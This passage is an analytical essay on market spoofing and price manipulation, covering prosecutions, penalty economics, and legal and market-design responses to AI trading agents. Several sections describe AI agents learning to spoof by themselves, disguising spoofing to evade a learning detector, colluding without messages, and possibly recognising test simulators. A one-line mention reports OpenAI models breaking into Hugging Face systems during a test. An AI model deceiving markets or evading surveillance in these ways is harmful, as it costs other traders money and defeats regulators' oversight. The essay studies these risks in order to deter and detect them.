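Investigators' methods may also exaggerate how often traders spoofed in groups. A trader who pleads guilty often agrees to help prosecutors, and knows most about close colleagues. Banking Dive reported that the verdicts against Nowak and Smith brought the number of Wall Street traders convicted in the Justice Department's campaign against spoofing to ten. If investigators had started with oil or wheat, the same number of convictions might have come from different desks. Stellmach, Kumar and colleagues (2022) report in *Two Former JPMorgan Precious Metals Traders Convicted in Spoofing Scheme* that the jury also acquitted Nowak and Smith of racketeering. That charge treated the desk as a criminal enterprise.

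In the bank cases, people mostly placed the orders by hand. For example, Flaum (2022), in *United States of America v. Cedric Chanu and James Vorley*, describes the Deutsche Bank orders as manual. The cases are good evidence of how people pass on a manipulative method, but they don't show that a program would find one. Such a method would probably spread faster in software, since a firm can copy a program exactly and run it in every market at once.

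### Firms accused of moving a reference price

Athena Capital Research, another high-speed firm in New York, used an algorithm to influence closing prices. Nasdaq sets each share's closing price in an auction, and shortly beforehand it publishes any imbalance between buyers and sellers. When there were too many buyers, Athena committed to selling shares in the auction. It then bought shares in the ordinary market during the last two seconds, which pushed up the price it would get in the auction. It did the reverse when there were too many sellers.

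The SEC found that Athena did this with thousands of stocks between June and December 2009, often accounting for more than 70 per cent of Nasdaq trading in a stock during those final seconds. The firm called the algorithm "Gravy". In October 2014 it paid a penalty of $1 million without admitting or denying the findings. This was the SEC's first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm.

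Athena's case comes closer than the bank cases to a firm selecting a program for its profits. According to the SEC, the firm knew how its orders moved prices and adjusted its algorithms accordingly. A team that only compared results could have ended up with the same program, because an algorithm that left more of its buying until the last two seconds would have earned more. The SEC relied on evidence that Athena's staff understood how the firm's orders affected prices, so its case would have been much weaker against a firm whose software made the adjustment and whose managers saw only the profit.

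The case involving the largest sums is still undecided. On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, accused the American trading firm Jane Street of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. It alleged unlawful gains of ₹48.43 billion (about $503 million). According to SEBI, the firm bought bank shares and futures in the morning, which raised the index, while taking a much larger position in options that would gain if the index fell. Later it sold the shares and futures.

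SEBI's order gives 17 January 2024 as its main example. SEBI says Jane Street lost about ₹62 crore on shares and futures that day and made about ₹735 crore on options. If SEBI is right, this is a real-world version of the earlier example of a trader with a contract on a benchmark.

Jane Street denies manipulating the market. Its lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the index's shares rose when the firm sold and that they moved regardless of its trading (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The firm also says that earlier inquiries by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). SEBI barred the firm from trading, then lifted the ban after the firm deposited the disputed sum. By October 2026 the firm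 had not resumed trading in India.

The tribunal has yet to rule on the accusation itself. Jane Street wants complete order logs, including the identities of the traders on the other side, to prepare its defence. SEBI replies that those identities are irrelevant because it doesn't allege collusion, and that it is still investigating. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on access to the records.

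The events that led to the order show that a rival may hire the people behind a very profitable strategy when it can't work out the method from market data. In April 2024 Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer, the hedge fund Millennium, accusing them of taking a secret strategy. Details that came out during the lawsuit showed that the strategy traded Indian options and had earned about $1 billion in 2023. Press reports about this prompted SEBI to look into Jane Street's trading. The parties settled the lawsuit that December. Nobody in the lawsuit alleged manipulation, and it isn't clear how far the disputed strategy overlapped with the trades in SEBI's order.

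Traders may also learn the method from publicity about a case. *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (The New Indian Express, September 2026) reported that SEBI had acted against two related Indian entities. SEBI says they used alternating futures trades to distort the prices of smaller, less liquid shares and so profit on options. The newspaper presents this as a repeat of the Jane Street case. The resemblance doesn't prove copying, since anyone who trades both shares and options could think of the idea. An investigator would want to check whether the two entities began before or after SEBI published its description of the method.

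### Penalties arrive late

In the settled cases, regulators estimated what each firm had gained, made it give that up and charged more on top. If a firm keeps its gain when nobody catches it, manipulation is worth trying on average when

gain > chance of being caught × total paid

The last column below gives the chance of being caught at which the two sides are equal.

| Firm | Trading ended | Settled | Gain | Total paid | Break-even chance |
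|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia's firm (CFTC settlement) | 2011 | 2013 | $1.4m | $2.8m | 50% |
| Tower | 2013 | 2019 | $10.5m | $67.4m | 16% |
| JPMorgan | 2016 | 2020 | $172m | $920m | 19% |

The figures Pillsbury gives for Coscia exclude his separate British fine and his prison sentence. A much smaller chance of being caught could deter a person who fears prison. But prison does not deter a program, and the figures for the two large firms suggest that monetary penalties alone deter them only if regulators catch about one manipulator in six.

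The delay before a penalty matters as much as its size, because short tests miss late penalties. Any review of Coscia's programs during the ten weeks they ran would have shown a large profit and no penalty. Eight consecutive annual reviews at JPMorgan would have shown the same.

### Enforcement since 2025

In August 2025, the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the convictions of the three JPMorgan traders (Kirsch 2025, *United States of America v. Gregg Smith, Michael Nowak, and Christopher Jordan*). The court rejected their argument that a false order isn't fraud because it doesn't misrepresent an essential element of the bargain. In December 2025, Nowak and Smith settled the CFTC's civil case. Smith accepted a $200,000 penalty and a permanent ban on spoofing, according to FX News Group's *CFTC lawsuit against former JPMorgan traders comes to an end*.

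New spoofing cases continue to appear, though several involve individuals trading on a small scale. *How One Trader's Spoofing Scheme Cost Him $357K in Penalties* (Chmiel, 2025) describes a trader who placed false orders in thinly traded options. In December 2025 the SEC settled with a medical resident who made nearly $374,000 by spoofing shares outside normal trading hours, using the accounts of friends and relatives.

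The SEC (2026) accused Mingran Wang, a Californian who ran a small hedge fund, of spoofing more than 150 thinly traded, US-listed foreign shares between October 2021 and November 2024. On two days in January 2023, Wang's trading made up the entire volume in one of the shares. Wang pleaded guilty to securities fraud in June 2026 and agreed to forfeit over $1.3 million, or about $430 for each of more than 3,000 instances of spoofing. Coscia made at most about $70 each time in some of the busiest markets in the world. Gu and colleagues' simulated spoofers also did best in illiquid markets, if they set their prices carefully.

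Wang placed the false orders through one broker and the real ones through another, often in his wife's name, so neither broker saw both halves of the scheme. Investigators also found notes on his computer. According to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, Wang wrote that the most important thing was to hide, and he planned to randomise the pattern, move from one share to another, and spoof less often even if it meant earning less.

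Surveillance also creates selection pressure, because it removes the manipulators it can recognise and leaves those who look different. Wang understood this and wrote it down, which helped prosecutors prove intent. A learning agent penalised for being flagged could arrive at the same tactics without leaving such a record, much as Byrd's agent stopped resembling a spoofer while the traders who read the order book kept losing money.

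### How much manipulation never reaches a court?

Lee, Eom and Park (2013), in *Microstructure-based manipulation*, used order records from the Korea Exchange to try to measure manipulation directly. At the time, the exchange displayed the total size of all orders on each side of the book, including orders priced too far from the market to be likely to trade. A trader could therefore place such orders to change the apparent balance of supply and demand at almost no risk.

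Lee and colleagues looked for large orders of this kind that the trader followed with an order on the other side and then withdrew. They found that traders used them strategically and made substantial extra profits. About half of the false orders accompanied day trading, and the targets tended to be small, volatile companies with low share prices. The study is better evidence than any prosecution that many separate traders can take up the same profitable trick, because its data weren't limited to traders who were caught, but it doesn't show how they learned it. The researchers also had to infer the purpose of each order from what happened next, so some may have been honest orders that the trader reconsidered.

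Do and Putniņš, in *Detecting Layering and Spoofing in Markets*, instead use prosecuted cases to develop signs of spoofing that others can look for in order data. The advantage is that a court or regulator has already established what the trader was doing. But the signs are based on manipulators who were caught, so, like Byrd's detector, they may miss manipulators who behave differently.

In *Stock Price Manipulation*, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimate that manipulators distort about 1 per cent of closing prices on the American and Canadian exchanges they studied, and that the authorities detect and prosecute only a small fraction of this manipulation. They used a statistical model to estimate both how often manipulation happens and how likely it is to lead to a prosecution. The results depend heavily on the model, because nobody can observe the undetected cases. If they are even roughly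 right, the chance of being caught is far below the one in six that would have deterred Tower or JPMorgan.

Manipulation that nobody designed is especially likely to be missing from the legal record. Every American conviction described above depended on evidence of intent. Park remembered Coscia's instructions, colleagues remembered what Smith and Nowak had taught them, and Wang kept notes. A program that learned to spoof by itself might leave no evidence except lopsided fill rates, and prosecutors with limited time would probably pursue other cases.

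Suppose, as an invented example, that designed and undesigned manipulation are equally common, but prosecutors catch 10 per cent of designed cases and only 0.5 per cent of undesigned ones. Out of 20 convictions, we should expect about one to involve undesigned manipulation, and there is a 38 per cent chance that none would. Now suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that undesigned manipulation is as common as designed manipulation or that it never happens. After seeing 20 convictions, all for designed manipulation, they should still give a 27 per cent chance that the two are equally common.

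Even that may overstate what we can learn from the record. The trading in the Coscia, Athena, Tower and JPMorgan cases had ended by 2016, when firms probably used learning agents much less than they do now. If few programs at the time were able to teach themselves to manipulate markets, prosecutors could not have found many that had.

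## Can law and market design turn selection against manipulation?

A penalty turns selection against manipulation if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain, and if it falls on whoever decides which programs keep running. Suppose a program earns an extra $1 million a year by manipulation, the head of its trading desk receives a tenth of this as a bonus, and a regulator fines the firm $20 million in the sixth year. The firm has lost more than three times what it gained, but the head of the desk has collected $600,000 and may have left. The firm could change this by holding bonuses back for several years and cancelling them if the firm is fined.

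Small firms create a different problem, because a firm can't pay more than it owns. If a firm has $2 million and regulators catch one manipulator in ten, no fine can deter a manipulation that earns more than $200,000. This matters for spoofing because small firms can do it with little capital. Courts can send people to prison instead, or the law can extend liability to the broker that connects the firm to the market.

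When retail customers use trading agents, the customer picks the agent, a developer trains the model and a broker passes on the orders. If only the customer pays the penalty for manipulation, the developer loses nothing until customers start to leave. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) notes that it is unsettled whether firms that license or enable such systems for retail users count as brokers under American securities law.

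### American law looks for intent

The Commodity Exchange Act, which governs American futures markets, defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...". The preceding clause bans "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading during a market's closing period. Congress did not use those words for spoofing, which supports the CFTC's view that recklessness isn't enough to prove it.

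Fraud-based rules are a little broader. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act requires scienter, which the Supreme Court described in 1976 as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Appeals courts have since accepted some forms of recklessness as scienter, and the CFTC's anti-fraud rule explicitly covers reckless conduct.

Byrd's agent, which learned to spoof by itself, shows how these rules can fail. A court can't fine or imprison a program, and its designer may not have intended any spoofing. There is a much stronger case against a manager who notices the false bids and leaves the program running, because that person knows what the orders are for. The spoofing ban therefore becomes effective only when somebody at the firm discovers the spoofing.

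Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, made a similar argument in a series of 2026 articles. According to the firm's summary, *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), Hall wrote that manipulation law assumes "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market" and that AI agents directly threaten this assumption. He wants Congress to act promptly instead of leaving regulators to develop the rules through trial and error, as they did with cryptocurrencies. In July, OpenAI's models broke into part of the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hall responded in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, where he asked whether anything could substitute for scienter when no person is behind a financial crime.

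Other lawyers see the same gap. In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette (2025) doubt that federal authorities' stated confidence in their existing powers is justified in criminal law. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) describes the difficulty of proving intent when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern by itself, and cites academic experiments in which this happened. Such experiments may gradually make recklessness easier to prove, because a firm that trains an agent on profit alone and lets it place and cancel orders can no longer plausibly claim that spoofing was unforeseeable.

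An agent like Mizuta's, which drove up a price using only real purchases, falls outside the spoofing ban because it cancels no orders. American courts disagree about whether a trader's purpose alone can make real trades manipulative, so a prosecutor would have to prove that purpose and might still lose.

### European law looks at effects

The main definition of manipulation in the EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers misleading orders and trades that are likely to hold a price at an artificial level, and it doesn't mention intent. The regulation also names algorithmic trading, and its examples of manipulation include placing or cancelling orders in ways that make it harder for others to identify genuine ones. On this wording, a firm whose agent learned to spoof has manipulated the market even if nobody at the firm knew. The same is true of a firm whose agent learned a pump-and-dump, if the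 purchases made the price artificial.

EU countries must let their regulators fine a manipulator up to at least three times its profit, and for companies the maximum must be at least €15 million or 15 per cent of annual turnover. If the firm also has to give up the profit, a fine of three times that profit deters manipulation once regulators catch more than one case in four. The regulation can also apply to individuals who took part in the decision to trade, subject to national law. The EU requires criminal penalties only for serious cases committed intentionally.

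A second set of European rules, under the MiFID II directive, applies before an algorithm starts trading. Firms must have controls to ensure that their systems can't be used for market abuse. They must test each algorithm separately from the live market, check that it doesn't behave in unintended ways, and be able to cancel all its orders at once. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise every new algorithm and every substantial update, so an identifiable person is responsible for selecting which algorithms trade.

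These rules fit a program that changes only when someone updates it. An agent that keeps learning may start spoofing months after someone approved it, without an update that would need authorisation. The rules also don't require the traders in a test to react to the program's orders, so a firm could test on recorded prices, which can't reveal spoofing.

In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021), Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl argue that trading systems whose decisions people can't explain are hard to reconcile with legal concepts of intent and causation. The European definition of manipulation largely avoids the problem of intent, but not the problem of causation. A regulator still has to show that the orders gave a misleading signal, and traders also place many large orders honestly and then cancel them.

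### Liability without intent

An intent requirement gives firms a reason not to test their agents for manipulation. If a firm finds that its agent spoofs and keeps using it, the firm has supplied the evidence of intent. Without testing, it can keep the profit and truthfully say that it didn't know.

In this invented example, a firm's learning agent has a 10 per cent chance of having learned to manipulate, which would earn the firm an extra $2 million. Regulators detect manipulation 20 per cent of the time and impose a $20 million penalty where the law allows it. For $100,000, the firm can buy either a weak test, which finds half of all manipulation, or a thorough one, which finds all of it. The firm stops any manipulation it finds. The table shows the firm's average gain or loss.

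| The firm is liable for | No test | Weak test | Thorough test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional manipulation | +$200,000 | $0 | −$100,000 |
| Manipulation it failed to test for | −$200,000 | $0 | −$100,000 |
| All manipulation | −$200,000 | −$200,000 | −$100,000 |

A firm that maximizes profit doesn't test under the first rule. Under the second, it buys the weak test, which protects it from liability and lets it keep the profits from whatever the test misses. It buys the thorough test only under the third rule, strict liability. But if regulators detect manipulation only 5 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is $1 million, which is less than the gain, so the firm won't test under any of these rules.

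Liability for recklessness falls somewhere between the first two rows, depending on whether a court thinks the firm ignored an obvious danger. The law would have to refer to recklessness about misleading others, not recklessness about cancellation. High-frequency traders already know that they will cancel most of their orders, so a ban on the latter would catch nearly all of them.

One advantage of liability for poor supervision is that regulators already use it. In 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent many unintended orders and lost the firm about $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million under a rule that requires brokers to control the orders they send to the market. The SEC didn't have to show that anyone at Knight meant to disrupt trading. A similar rule could require firms to test learning agents against simulated traders who react to the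 agents' orders, although the second row of the table suggests that firms would do only the minimum required.

For collusion, economist Markus Brunnermeier proposes going further. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), presented at the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium in August, he suggests holding firms liable for outcomes and making them prove their innocence, because AI traders may collude without leaving messages or showing any intent that people can interpret. This would make opaque programs more expensive to run, since a firm that can't explain its program would struggle to defend it. But it is hard to choose which outcome should trigger liability. Colliard and colleagues' market makers charged more than the competitive price without any threat to punish rivals who undercut them, and a market with few traders can have wide spreads for ordinary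 reasons.

### Would honest traders be punished?

Honest traders also hide their intentions. A market participant in WatersTechnology's *Spoofing* describes wanting to trade 1,000 shares but displaying only 100 to avoid moving the price, and asks whether that is deceit. The order book then understates supply or demand, and others may trade at prices they would have refused if they had known about the full order. Exchanges permit such orders, and the trader does intend to trade all 1,000 shares. A law whose only test was whether the order book gave a false picture could still apply to this trader.

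Market makers have more to fear, because they place and cancel orders all day. Some of the programs in Cartea and colleagues' analysis would benefit from having their large bids filled, yet their orders can look like those of a program that would not. Europe's defence for following an accepted market practice gives market makers little protection, because regulators have formally accepted few practices. Honest market makers mostly rely on regulators not to treat their cancellations as misleading.

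Even an accurate detector would falsely accuse many honest traders. At the error rate of Byrd's detector in testing, 100 million honest sequences would produce about 7,100 false accusations. If this risk led market makers to withdraw, everyone else would pay wider spreads. The remaining market would also be easier to spoof, judging by Gu and colleagues' simulations.

An investigator could try to distinguish a spoofing program from an honest market maker by running it in a simulator twice, once with traders who react to displayed orders and once with traders who ignore them. An honest market maker would have reason to post its large bids in both runs because it wants them filled, whereas a spoofer, given time to adjust, would stop posting them when nobody reacted. Courts can't rerun a human trader's decisions this way, so a program's learned intention may eventually be easier to examine than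 a human's. The method is less reliable for language models, which may recognise the simulator.

### Changing what spoofing earns

Exchanges can also make manipulation less profitable without deciding who is guilty. In *Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (2018), Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman tested an exchange that hides a fixed number of the best price levels on each side of the order book. A spoofer's false bid has the most influence near the best price, but orders there are now hidden, and a bid far enough away to be visible has less influence. The spoofer also can't see the best price, so it risks having its bid filled.

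Hiding part of the order book also takes information away from honest traders. Wang and colleagues let these traders choose whether to read the book, and found that hiding part of it reduced manipulation and left traders better off overall in some markets but not in all. They also designed spoofers that placed small orders to discover the hidden prices, but the effort and risk of doing this outweighed what the spoofers gained.

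The earlier model of manipulators and book readers suggests why such a rule might work better than a higher fine. In the version where readers compete and the penalty is 1, about 7.5 per cent of potential manipulators are active. Suppose that hiding some orders halves the most a manipulator can earn, from 4 to 2, but also reduces the value of reading an honest book by a fifth, from 1 to 0.8. The active share then falls to 3 per cent. Doubling the penalty instead would reduce it only to 5 per cent.

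Minimum resting times would keep every order in the book for a set period before its owner could cancel it. This would weaken the spoofer's main advantage, that the false orders almost never trade. Coscia's bid for 122 lots of oil lasted 43 milliseconds. If someone had filled it and the price had then fallen by two cents, Coscia would have lost $2,440, compared with the $340 the program made on its 17 lots. The strategy would have lost money if such losses occurred more than about once in seven attempts.

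Requiring orders to stay open for at least one second would have affected over 99 per cent of Coscia's large orders on ICE, but also about 35 per cent of other high-frequency traders' large orders. A market maker that can't cancel when news arrives has to trade at the old price with whoever reacts first. It would protect itself by quoting worse prices or smaller amounts, which would make the market less liquid.

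Cancellation fees have a similar problem. Coscia made $1.4 million from more than 450,000 large orders, or about $3 per order, so a fee slightly above $3 per cancellation would have eliminated the profit. But a trader who cancels 98 per cent of orders makes 49 cancellations for every order that trades, and would pay about $150 in fees per completed order. In the oil market described earlier, a market maker who earned the full two-cent spread on an average order of two lots would make $40, which would not cover those fees.

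European law allows exchanges to charge more to traders who cancel an unusually high share of their orders. Such a fee might not have applied to Coscia. About 11 per cent of all his orders on ICE traded, counting the small ones, while the cancellation rate he gave for high-frequency traders in general implies that only 2 per cent of their orders trade. A fee would have to distinguish large orders from small ones, or charge more for orders cancelled within milliseconds. A learning agent would then find the combination of size and delay that cost it least.

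### Trading in batches

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then fills all the matching ones at a single price. Traders don't see one another's new orders until the auction is over. A false bid therefore misleads nobody if its owner withdraws it before the auction, and it may be filled if left in. Honest traders have to wait a fraction of a second, but they are less exposed to faster rivals.

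Batching doesn't remove every false order, because a bid priced too low to trade could still be in the order book after the auction. Batching also doesn't protect the auction price from trades made outside the auction, such as Athena's purchases just before Nasdaq's close. Some exchanges end auctions at a random moment, which makes this kind of manipulation harder because the manipulator has to keep pushing the price without knowing when to stop.

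To prevent collusion, Brunnermeier recommends frequent batch auctions, random clearing times and less detailed public data, which would make it harder for traders to identify and quickly punish anyone who stopped colluding. However, the market in Dou and colleagues' main experiment already worked in batches, and the programs still colluded by watching the price. A real market can hardly hide prices from its traders, and making prices noisier could encourage the kind of collusion that depends on bad luck. Brunnermeier also suggests requiring firms to use different kinds of trading program, since similar programs may find it easier to coordinate.

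None of these rules does much to stop a pump-and-dump carried out with real trades. A daily limit on price changes barely affected the investor's profits in Zhou and colleagues' study. Brunnermeier warns that AI traders could exploit automatic trading halts, for example by triggering one to shut out rivals or by preparing for the auction that reopens the market.

### Better surveillance

More detection raises the expected penalty under any of these laws. CFTC chairman Michael Selig says the agency is building AI to police its markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported in December that agencies were using AI to monitor traders' exposures and communications. Reading communications is a good way to catch people who teach one another to spoof, but an agent that learned to spoof by itself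 leaves no such messages. To catch these agents, regulators will need tools that analyse orders.

Surveillance that removes only the manipulation it detects can select for manipulation that is harder to detect, though the result isn't always bad. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes an order-placing program that learned to disguise spoofing as market making. When researchers trained it against a detector that was also learning, it eventually had to become an honest market maker to avoid detection. A detector that keeps learning seems more promising than a fixed one like Byrd's, though such a detector is much easier to train in a simulated market, where the researchers know which orders are false.

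Kurshan and colleagues propose several layers of monitoring. Each trading program would have its own detector, a second layer would combine all of a firm's orders, and a regulator's system would monitor trading across firms. The second layer could catch agents that divide a spoofing scheme between them, with one placing the false orders and another the real ones. The third could catch a scheme spread over several brokers, as Wang's was. Nobody has yet tested the whole arrangement, and the regulator's layer would need firms to share data they now keep private.

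### The Bank of England and herding

The Bank of England has said more than most authorities about trading agents in 2026, but its main concern is herding, in which agents respond alike to the same news and all try to sell at once. Herding can cause a crash without anyone sending a false signal or profiting from it. Competition could also select for manipulation in a calm market where nobody noticed anything wrong.

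In April the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank's tests would focus on herding. In June Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, said the Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden (2026) says in *Agents of change* that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

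Breeden also said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it would be unrealistic to expect a person to check everything an agent does. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, treated this as a possible change of policy after the Bank had spent years calling existing rules sufficient. New rules that specify who is responsible for an agent's behaviour could help prevent manipulation as well as herding.

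Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has paid more attention to collusion. In a 2024 speech, he warned that trading agents might collude in ways that evade detection, and that heads of trading would be held responsible if things went wrong (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). Heads of trading are close to the people a penalty has to reach. In October 2025, he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, he was warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

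Later that month, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control both individual agents and groups of them. Its summary links this mainly to cyber and operational risks. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the committee considered what might happen when many agents respond to similar information, which is again a concern about herding.

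The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called in September for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). Such a switch might stop a crash, but nobody would have a reason to use it against a program that spoofs for a few hundred milliseconds at a time. Brunnermeier doubts that it would work even in a crash, because algorithms supply most of the market's liquidity and switching them off could make the crash worse. He would keep a separate market for slower human trading, so that trading could move there when the switch was used.

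### Putting the public interest into the reward

Breeden raised the possibility of including public-policy goals in agents' objectives. Brunnermeier similarly concludes that alignment has to come from within the agent, through its reward function, because people may be unable to understand its strategies well enough to control them from outside. To discourage manipulation, the reward could be the agent's profit minus the losses it causes by misleading others. Someone would first have to measure those losses, which is easy in a simulator and very difficult in a real market.

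For a better reward to reduce spoofing, the firm also has to choose the program trained with it. Byrd's agents earned about $40,000 a day less when a detector discouraged them from spoofing, so a firm that compared only profits would keep the version that spoofed. It would have a financial reason to choose the other version only if the expected penalty for spoofing exceeded about $40,000 per trading day and whoever made the choice had to pay it.
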